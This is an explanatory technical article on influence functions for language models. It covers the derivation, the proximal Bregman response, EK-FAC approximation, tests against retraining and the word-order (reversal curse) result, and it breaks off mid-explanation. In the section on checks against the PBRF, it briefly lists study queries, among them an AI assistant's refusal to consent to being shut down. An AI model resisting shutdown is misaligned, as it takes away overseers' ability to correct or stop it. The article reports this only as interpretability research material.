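# Do influence functions predict how language models generalise? The reversal curse and other tests by training

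## What an influence function predicts

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples carried slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much an estimate depends on individual data points. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) described the underlying quantity as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s mostly applied these tools to small problems with a few dozen data points and a handful of parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

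Grosse and colleagues wanted to know which training texts make a given answer more probable, in order to understand how a model generalises from its training data. Their scores imply predictions about what a model will and will not learn from a text. We can test these predictions by training models, but first we need to know what quantity an influence function estimates.

### Probabilities, loss and gradients

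A language model predicts the next word from the words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In practice it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if a model given the prompt "The first President of the United States was" assigns "George" a probability of 0.5 and then assigns "Washington" 0.9, the completion "George Washington" has probability 0.45. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this number, the log-probability, because logarithms turn products into sums. Here it is −0.69 − 0.11 = −0.80, in units called nats. A query is a prompt together with the completion whose probability someone wants to trace back to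 the training data.

The loss on one training sequence is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

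At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples are generally nonzero but average to zero. Each example still pulls the parameters in its own direction. An influence function calculates where the parameters would settle if one example's pull became slightly stronger or weaker.

### From retraining to a formula

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a dataset of N examples takes N further training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) instead considers what would change if the dataset contained one more copy of an example, but it also rules out repeated retraining as prohibitively expensive.

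The classical formula replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a continuous weight. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, J(θ) for the average loss over the N training examples, and θ₀ for the parameters that minimise J. Now give one example z an extra weight ε and define

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 0 gives θ₀. Setting it to 1/N has the same effect as adding a copy of z. Setting it to −1/N cancels the term that z already contributes to the average, which removes z. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) starts from this last case and derives the formula in three steps.

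Because θ(ε) is a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This equation holds for every small ε, so its left side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. At ε = 0 the derivative is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the average loss curves around θ₀. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

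dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The last step carries this shift over to the query. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the query's completion. By the chain rule,

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

With ε = 1/N, the right-hand side is the influence score of z on the query.

The formula has three factors. The training gradient ∇L(z, θ₀) describes how strongly, and in which direction, z still pulls on the trained model's parameters. It is zero for an example the model already fits perfectly, so that example scores zero. The query gradient ∇f(θ₀) shows which parameter changes would make the completion more probable. The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients, and Koh and Liang interpret it as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the loss curves steeply, even a small parameter change makes the model fit the rest of the data much worse, so the parameters barely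 move. The same pull moves them much further in a flat direction. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also concludes that pulls along the flattest directions produce the largest changes, based on the exact leave-one-out relation for a class of simpler fitted models.

The gradient dot product, the simplest influence score, leaves out the curvature and can be badly wrong. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap. When they included the curvature, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

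The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers. Koh and Liang compute how extra weight on a training example changes the query's loss, so a helpful example gets a negative number. Sindlinger and colleagues compute how removing the example changes the loss, so a helpful example gets a positive number. Grosse and colleagues use the easiest convention to read. They compute how adding an example changes the log-probability of a completion, so a positive score means that adding the example makes the completion more probable.

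Because the estimate is linear in ε, it predicts that adding an example (ε = +1/N) and removing it (ε = −1/N) have effects of equal size and opposite sign. The true response is usually nonlinear, so the actual effects may not be equal and opposite.

### A worked example

Suppose we fit a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising the average squared loss (θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 3. An influence function estimates how far the best fit would move without the 6.

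The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2(3 − 6) = −6, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2, so the formula gives dθ/dε = −(−6)/2 = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε = −1/4, so the predicted shift is −0.75. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, an actual shift of −1.0. For adding a second 6, the formula predicts a shift of +0.75, but the mean of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6 is 3.6, a shift of only +0.6.

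The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the original dataset, and the 6 supplies a quarter of that curvature. Removing the 6 lowers the curvature, so the parameter moves further than predicted. For a mean m of N points, the predicted shift on removing x is (m − x)/N and the true shift is (m − x)/(N − 1). The ratio of predicted to true shift is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.75 for four points, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999999 for a million. It approaches 1 as the dataset grows because each example supplies a smaller share of the curvature.

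*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general version of this result for linear regression. The true effect of removing a point equals the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it determines its own fitted value. For a mean, every point has leverage 1/N, so all the estimates are too small by the same proportion and their ranking is unchanged. In a regression with outliers, leverage varies from point to point, and the paper constructs a case where the point with the highest influence score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most.

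The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one, but actual effects don't always add up this way. In the small dataset, removing the 3 alone leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 6 alone lowers it by 1.0, but removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean of 1.5 is 1.5 below the original. Adding the separate effects would therefore give the wrong answer even if each were known exactly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested group predictions by removing groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training points from simple classifiers on five datasets. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions tended to be too small. The paper also gives theoretical counterexamples, so this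 agreement is not guaranteed for other datasets and models.

### Reading a score in nats

For a language model, an influence score is a predicted change in log-probability. A score of 1 predicts that adding one copy of the training sequence would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by e, about 2.72. A completion with probability 0.001 would rise to about 0.0027. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of about 1.11, and a score of −1 to a factor of about 0.37.

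Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare in their 52-billion-parameter model, and no training sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose distributions they plotted. In one query, an AI assistant refuses a proposed trade between its helpfulness and its harmlessness. The influential sequence they print for this query and the largest model has a score of 0.126, which predicts a 13% rise in the probability of the whole answer. A completion of that length carries far more than 1 nat of information, so they concluded that the model had learned such answers from many sequences rather than a few.

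The score covers the entire completion, so a gain of 1 nat spread over fifty tokens is only 0.02 nats per token. The straight-line estimate also has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so a completion that already has probability 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 nats. Some papers rescale their scores. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the factor 1/N and divide each gradient by its length, which keeps a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the list. Their scores can rank training examples but no longer measure a change in nats.

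### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice, that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction around it, and that training has brought the model to that point. A standard simple classifier, logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, meets these conditions. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They then took the 500 training images with the largest scores for a chosen test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

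Neural networks usually violate these conditions. Their loss surfaces have flat directions, which leave H without an inverse, and directions that curve downwards. Developers also generally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Finally, a network can have many equally good solutions, so retraining from a fresh random start may end somewhere quite different from retraining that begins at the finished model, whereas both would end in the same place if the loss had a single minimum. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) calls the first a cold start and the second a warm start.

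Koh and Liang tested one small neural network that had not converged. They added a small constant to the curvature, which is called damping, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining run started from the trained parameters rather than from scratch. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining more widely in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), and found good agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for neural networks. They argue that in a neural network the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the change that results from fitting one example more or less closely while holding the model near its trained state.

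*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, therefore treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without that sentence.

### Three questions that need separate evidence

Whether influence functions "work" for language models depends on whether "work" means that the computation returns the number the formula defines, that this number agrees with the result of actually retraining the model, or that it predicts how a model will handle new kinds of input.

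Nobody can invert the Hessian of a model with billions of parameters, so every score for a large model depends on an approximation of the curvature, such as EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer method that Grosse and colleagues used. They checked the numerical accuracy of their scores against the PBRF, but they state that they did not address how well the PBRF itself captures the training phenomena of interest.

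An influence function can be computed correctly and still disagree with retraining. In the four-number example, the formula gives exactly −0.75, but the refitted mean moved by −1.0. Only retraining can measure that gap. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to evaluate scores. One compares predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data, and the other checks whether known supporting examples rank at the top. The ranking test requires no retraining, but a method could pass it while getting the size of every effect wrong.

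A method might predict the effects of retraining well on average, over queries that resemble the training text, and still fail to predict how a model generalises to new kinds of input. Another method's scores could get the size of the effects wrong but correctly separate the texts that help with a query from those that do not. For the reversal curse, the scores implied that text stating "A is B" barely helps with a query that gives B and asks for A. Testing that prediction requires training a model on the statement in that order only and measuring how probable A becomes when the prompt gives B.

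## How the score is computed for a large model, and what it was checked against

To apply influence functions to large language models, researchers have redefined the quantity that the score estimates and approximated the curvature layer by layer.

### Why the classical derivation fails

A neural network can have many equally good solutions, so there is no single new optimum for θ(ε) to follow when the dataset changes. The Hessian also causes problems, because H⁻¹ divides the training example's gradient along each of a set of perpendicular directions by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, the eigenvalue is close to zero, so a tiny gradient produces an enormous predicted shift. In a direction with negative curvature, the formula predicts that giving an example more weight moves the parameters in a way that makes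 them fit that example worse.

Damping adds a constant, λ, to every eigenvalue, but it makes them all positive only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative one. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier trained with a regularisation constant of about 0.0001. Most eigenvalues of such networks lie near zero, so a damping constant above 5 would be much larger than the curvature in most directions, and the score would be little more than a gradient dot product.

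Stopping training early complicates the comparison with retraining. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, suppose training stops with the parameter at 2.5, short of the mean of 3. If training resumes without the 6, the parameter falls by 0.5 to 2. If it resumes with all four numbers, the parameter rises by 0.5 to 3. Leaving out the 6 therefore lowers the final parameter by 1.0, but a comparison with the stopped model shows only half of that, because it omits the rise that further training would have produced.

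### Early tests against leave-one-out retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured how much these violations matter. They removed training points one at a time, continued training from the finished model, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones.

The first tests used a dataset of flower measurements and networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks with eight layers also did considerably worse than shallow ones. Numerical error in the inverse cannot explain these drops, because the inverse was exact.

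For classifiers of handwritten digits, all trained with weight decay, the researchers took the test image with the highest loss and retrained without each of its 40 top-scoring training images in turn. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. But on a dataset of small colour photographs, ResNet-18 reached 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it, the reverse of the flower result. Even for the smallest digit classifier, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and they fell when the removed images came from the 30th percentile of scores instead of the top.

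Basu and colleagues also ran the test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they chose. Retraining was an unreliable measure here. When they trained the original model for two more passes over the full dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of one photograph in 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence against the formula. For datasets this large, Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples, as later tests on random subsets of the data do.

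### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues set out to find where the disagreement comes from. They moved from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measured how far the model's outputs moved at each step:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random start and retraining from the finished model.
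- The proximity gap comes from penalising movement away from the finished model's parameters, which is what damping does implicitly.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training labels with the finished model's own predictions, so that the model has no reason to keep learning from the rest of the data.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing the true response with a straight-line estimate.
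- The solver error comes from computing that estimate with an approximate inverse.

For each network, they repeated the procedure with 20 randomly chosen training examples. The table gives the average distance between the outputs before and after each step, for five of the networks. The distances can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the networks have different kinds of output.

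| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
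| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression meets the classical assumptions, and all five of its distances round to zero. In the three image networks, the linearisation and solver errors together make up less than 1% of the total. In the transformer, the only language model in the study, they make up about 5%, and the largest contribution comes from stopping training early.

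Bae and colleagues call the first three sources "gaps" because each changes the quantity being estimated, and the last two "errors" because they are mistakes in estimating the final quantity. This is the PBRF, the response of a model held near its trained state. For a small digit classifier, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished model and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Twenty deletions are too few to distinguish correlations as small as 0.09 from zero, but enough to show that the PBRF is the much closer match.

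In a further experiment, the researchers separated the effect of a deletion from the effect of extra training, as in the four-number example. They continued training twice, once with the full dataset and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the two resulting models. On four datasets, this raised the correlation with the influence estimates from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure in those tests therefore came from comparing a retrained model with one that had received less training.

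The two groups disagree on some points. Basu and colleagues got similar results from retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished model, but Bae and colleagues found a large gap between the two in every neural network they tested. Bae and colleagues also saw no strong effect of depth. Both groups found that weight decay generally brings the estimates closer to the results of retraining. This makes sense because weight decay pushes the loss towards the single-minimum shape that the derivation assumes.

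### The proximal Bregman response function

Write θₛ for the parameters of the finished model, whether or not training converged, and h(θ, x) for the model's outputs on an input x. The PBRF gives example z an extra weight ε and defines

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training inputs close to what they were. D is a Bregman divergence. If ℓ(y) is the loss when the model outputs y, and yₛ is the finished model's output, then

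D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ).

This is the amount by which the loss at y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from yₛ. For squared error it simplifies to (y − yₛ)², which does not depend on the correct label. For a language model, it measures how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the finished model's, so the model is kept close to its own predictions, including the wrong ones.

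The second term makes the model fit z more closely if ε is positive and less closely if ε is negative. The third term penalises changes to the parameters themselves, with a strength set by the damping constant λ.

When ε is zero, the first and third terms are both zero at θₛ and cannot be negative anywhere, so θₛ is a minimum even if training stopped early. The same steps as in the classical derivation then give, at ε = 0,

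(G + λI) · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θₛ) = 0,

and therefore

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ).

The first term gives the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the third gives the identity matrix I. G is the average of JᵀKJ over the training data, where J describes how the outputs change with the parameters and K is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs.

The ordinary Hessian has a part that G lacks, which describes how the outputs curve as the parameters change. This part scales with the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the PBRF that gradient is zero at θₛ, because D is flat where the new and old outputs agree, so the part vanishes. The negative curvature came from this part, since the usual losses are convex in the outputs. G therefore has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

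The influence score for a large model is then −(1/N) ∇f(θₛ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ), where f is still the log-probability of the query's completion. It is a linear estimate of how the PBRF changes f when z gets an extra weight of 1/N. This has become a standard way to explain the method. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers the PBRF and the Gauss-Newton matrix together as part of gradient-based attribution.

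Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping (a larger λ) reduced the linearisation and solver errors, because the parameters stay closer to θₛ and the inverse is easier to compute. But it also widened the gap between the PBRF and ordinary retraining. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" proposes evaluating influence estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of leave-one-out retraining, and points out that many uses do not need exact retraining effects. In one test, 10% of the training images of handwritten digits had random labels. Inspecting the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores for influence on themselves uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels. This supports using the PBRF to debug a dataset. It does not show what a model would have learned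 from different data, because the PBRF starts with a model that has already learned from a training example and asks how the model would change if it fit that example slightly more or less.

### What a local response leaves out

G is derived by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θₛ. Grosse and colleagues say that their method cannot represent kinds of learning that need several groups of parameters to change together. Their example is the formation of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They also expect the method to miss wholesale reorganisations of a model's internal representations.

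An influence score near zero can mean that a text would not help with a query, or that it would help in a way the linear estimate cannot represent. For example, if a model has two parameters, u and v, both equal to zero, and its output is u × v, changing either one alone has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is every influence score, even though training that moved both parameters would change the output.

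### How quickly predictions fade

Schioppa and colleagues examined what happens as training continues after a small change in the data. They first showed that the classical formula can still work when the loss has no single minimum. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at a point where the gradient is zero, a small change in the loss moves that point slightly, and the formula correctly gives the direction of the move. But training on the changed loss is not guaranteed to end at the new point.

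Two training runs that differ only slightly can drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between their parameters can grow at most exponentially with the cumulative learning rate (the sum of the step sizes so far). To test whether real runs come near this limit, they started from a partly trained model, gave 16 training examples extra weight, and compared the result with an unchanged run that used the same batches in the same order. The distance grew exponentially, in two phases, for both an image classifier and BERT, an older language model they trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. In BERT's slower second phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of cumulative learning rate. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, the distance would multiply by e roughly every 800 to 3,300 steps.

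To see what this does to influence scores, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and tracked the loss on 16 test examples after every step. They again kept the order of the data fixed, so seed noise could not account for the results. After a few steps, the scores for BERT predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For the image classifier ResNet, the correlation peaked at only about 0.3, with the gradient dot product, and declined more slowly. The correlation also faded in T5, another language model, and in a vision transformer.

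The choice of solver also mattered. Conjugate gradients, a common method for computing the inverse, assumes that all curvatures are positive. Predictions made with it did not correlate with the measured changes at any stage. Switching to a related method that allows negative curvature restored the early correlation. Influence functions may therefore fail a test because of the numerical method used to compute them.

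Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that comparing them with full retraining is a mistake. Their own results fit this view. In 14 cases where a model had misclassified an online comment, they found an influential training example with a wrong label. Training on the corrected example fixed the model's error after 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 steps when they shuffled the examples among the cases.

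These experiments measured the effects of tiny changes in the weight of single examples, which are the hardest effects to recover from a long training run. The results give a reason to doubt that a score computed at the end of pretraining describes what an individual text contributed when the model was trained on it, perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. Predictions about larger groups of examples, or about effects averaged over many runs, could still be accurate.

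### From LiSSA to EK-FAC

Approximating the PBRF still requires multiplying a vector by (G + λI)⁻¹. For a model with 810 million parameters, G has about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, which is too many to store, so every practical method avoids writing the matrix out.

Applying the inverse to the query gradient first gives one vector per query. The score of any training sequence is then the dot product of that vector with the sequence's own gradient, so scoring a thousand training sequences takes one inverse calculation per query instead of a thousand.

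LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang used, finds the query's vector by repeated approximation. For a number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

The same series works for a suitably scaled matrix, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. Each extra term requires multiplying G by a vector, which software can do without constructing G. At each step, LiSSA estimates this product from a random batch of training data.

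The series converges slowly in flat directions. If a is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the first hundred terms add up to only 63. Stopping too soon gives flat directions too little weight, which acts like additional damping. Accurate answers often take thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient. The whole process must be repeated for every new query.

EK-FAC instead fits a simplified version of G that is easy to invert. Grosse and colleagues fit it once for each model and reuse it for every query. The method makes several approximations.

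It begins by ignoring all interactions between layers, which splits G into separate blocks, one for each layer's weight matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries.

The next approximation shrinks the block. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the activations a that enter the layer, and the gradient s of the log-probability at the layer's outputs. The exact block is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. If a and s were statistically independent, the average of the product would equal the product of the averages:

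block ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ.

A has 1 million entries and S has 16 million, so together they need about a millionth of the storage of the full block. The method estimates S using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of the true next tokens, because for a language model this sampling reproduces G.

The product A ⊗ S has a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, uses these eigenvalues unchanged, although their accuracy depends on the independence assumption. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one again by projecting actual gradients onto it and averaging the squares of the results. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this correction requires one extra pass over the data used for fitting.

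The correction matters particularly for language models, because the gradient for a training sequence is a sum over its tokens. The average square of that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens if their gradients are independent, and to the square of that number if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues used 512-token sequences, for which the two cases differ by a factor of 512. They suggest that directions related to grammar may behave more like the independent case, and directions related to a document's topic more like the identical one. EK-FAC computes A and S as if tokens were independent, but measures the corrected eigenvalues on whole sequences. It still leaves out any interaction between its chosen directions.

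Finally, damping adds λ to each eigenvalue so that directions with zero curvature don't get infinite weight. To apply the inverse, the method rotates the query gradient into the chosen directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates the result back. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. A direction with zero curvature then gets 11 times the weight of one with average curvature, because their divisors are 0.1 and 1.1 times the average eigenvalue.

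EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. In the example layer, the directions and eigenvalues take up 5.25 times as much space as the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the interactions between the blocks. On the 810-million-parameter model, this extra approximation changed the scores only slightly.

### Which parameters and texts the scores cover

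Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. They treated the attention layers and token embeddings as fixed. The MLP layers contain most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But the scores leave out anything the model would learn from a text through changes to its attention layers. This could matter for a question about word order, because the attention layers move information between tokens.

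Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. Computing them for the entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which was millions of dollars. One solution was to use a variant of BM25, a text-search method, to select the 10,000 sequences that had the most distinctive words in common with the query. This is fast, but it misses any text that influences the query without sharing its vocabulary.

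Their other solution was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries. They compressed the query vectors so that hundreds fitted in memory, with negligible effect on the scores. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million sequences this way, or about 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the corpus, and they say they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

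Grosse and colleagues also filtered the results. Some high-scoring sequences got nearly all of their influence from a few tokens and often looked irrelevant to the query. The researchers marked these as spurious and usually showed the highest-scoring sequence that remained, although they did not know whether these cases came from errors in the method or from real patterns of influence. The printed examples are therefore somewhat easier to interpret than the raw rankings.

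All of the scores are for pretrained models. Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant, which was a larger, fine-tuned model. The scores can suggest why a pretrained model might give an answer like the assistant's, but not why fine-tuning led the assistant to give that answer rather than another.

### The check against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the results of optimising the PBRF's objective directly. This tests the linearisation and EK-FAC together, because the direct optimisation uses neither. They also compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the gradient dot product, which is the same formula with G replaced by the identity matrix.

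The small-scale tests covered two regression datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked a random test example, computed its influence scores for 500 random training examples, and correlated the scores with the PBRF. They repeated this ten times with different test examples. The networks were small enough for them to optimise the PBRF objective until it converged.

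They then used a similar set-up for the 810-million-parameter language model, with five queries. Two were factual, about how economists measure inflation and the Canadian prime minister. The others included an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down and its plan for making paperclips. For a model this size, they could only approximate the PBRF by running many optimisation steps. They caution that they cannot be confident the solution is accurate for large models.

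On every dataset and on the language model, EK-FAC correlated better with the PBRF than the gradient dot product did, and about as well as LiSSA. Using the curvature therefore made the estimates more accurate. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries.

The methods also selected different texts. In a search of 100,000 sequences for the inflation query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 for the gradient dot product, though shared words are a crude sign of relevance. EK-FAC's top result was an article on Social Security that explained how the government measures inflation. The gradient dot product's top result was a text about damaged cars, which has no obvious connection to the query.

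The check covers less than the scores are later used for. A correlation does not test the scores' absolute size, so every predicted gain in nats could be wrong by the same factor. Random sampling also provides little evidence about the most influential texts. A sample of 500 sequences has only about a 5% chance of including one from the top 0.01%, and Grosse and colleagues take the examples they interpret from that range. They also ran the comparison on a model about 64 times smaller than their largest one.

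Grosse and colleagues checked their scores only against the PBRF, and never tested whether the PBRF matches what happens when a language model trains on different data.

Fine-tuning experiments come closer to the PBRF than a new pretraining run would. They start from the finished model and take a limited number of steps, which removes the warm-start gap and leaves less time for predictions to lose accuracy. But a model that trains repeatedly on a few new facts can move well beyond the range where a linear estimate is accurate. Grosse and colleagues also warn that the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on which of many possible solutions the optimiser tends to reach, and current influence functions do not model that tendency.

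## The word-order result in influence scores

In one query, Grosse and colleagues traced the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington". The training sequences with the highest scores contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", and the phrase consistently came before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote sentences about invented facts and scored those. When the name came before the description, linking the two added almost nothing to the score.

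### The first President

The passages printed for the smallest, 810-million-parameter model show the pattern in ordinary text. One describes how power passed from "the first President of the United States", George Washington, to John Adams. In another, a blogger complains that American schools teach that the first president was George Washington but leave out those who held the title before the Constitution. For the larger models, the phrasing varied a lot but the order stayed the same.

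This is weak evidence by itself. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) points out that the description-first order might be more common in the training data. Long passages can also contain both orders. One of the three top-scoring passages, about the election of 1792, puts the name first in the phrase "George Washington as President of the United States".

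The search method probably did not create the pattern. The three top-scoring passages came from a scan of unfiltered data. A fourth came from the text-search filter, which checks whether a word occurs in a document but not where.

### Invented facts

Grosse and colleagues used two queries about fictional things. One pairs the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the completion "Zorald Pfaff", and the other pairs "Gleem is composed of" with "hydrogenium and oxium". Because these facts are invented, a model would have to learn a new association. The researchers report similar patterns for real facts.

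They then wrote six groups of training sentences for each query and computed their influence scores. This takes little compute, because there is no corpus to search and each sentence needs only one gradient. The table shows the results for the Astrobia query.

| Training sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Same fact, reworded, with the name after the description | About as high as for an exact copy of the query |
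| Description only, without the name | Near zero |
| Name after the description, but with a different meaning | Lower than for an exact copy |
| Unrelated sentence | Near zero |
| Same fact, with the name before the description | Much lower than for an exact copy, but above zero |
| Name only, without the description | About the same as for the full name-first sentence |

The first four groups rule out simpler explanations for the effect of order. The reworded sentences kept their influence, so the score does not depend on an exact match with the query. If every change of wording lowered the score, the drop after reversing a sentence would not be evidence of an effect of order in particular.

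Removing the name reduced the influence to near zero, so a text about the presidency of Astrobia does not help unless it also contains the answer. Changing the meaning lowered the score even when the name still came last. Giving Zorald Pfaff a different office would be such a change. The score therefore depends on what the sentence states as well as which words it contains. The unrelated sentences show that the method does not give every text a high score.

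The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", states the same fact in nearly the same words, but its score was much lower. The score was still above zero, and it stayed the same in the last group, where everything except the name was removed. This suggests that the remaining influence came from the name rather than the fact.

The gleem query gave the same pattern. For its last group, the researchers took a sentence that mentioned hydrogenium and oxium before gleem and removed the word "gleem". The sentence no longer connected the two ingredients to the substance in the query, but its score hardly changed.

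### Why the remaining influence comes from the name

We can see why the last comparison is informative by splitting the score into contributions from individual tokens. The gradient for a training sentence is a sum over its tokens, and the score is linear in that gradient, so it splits in the same way:

score of a sentence = sum over its tokens of the contribution from learning to predict that token.

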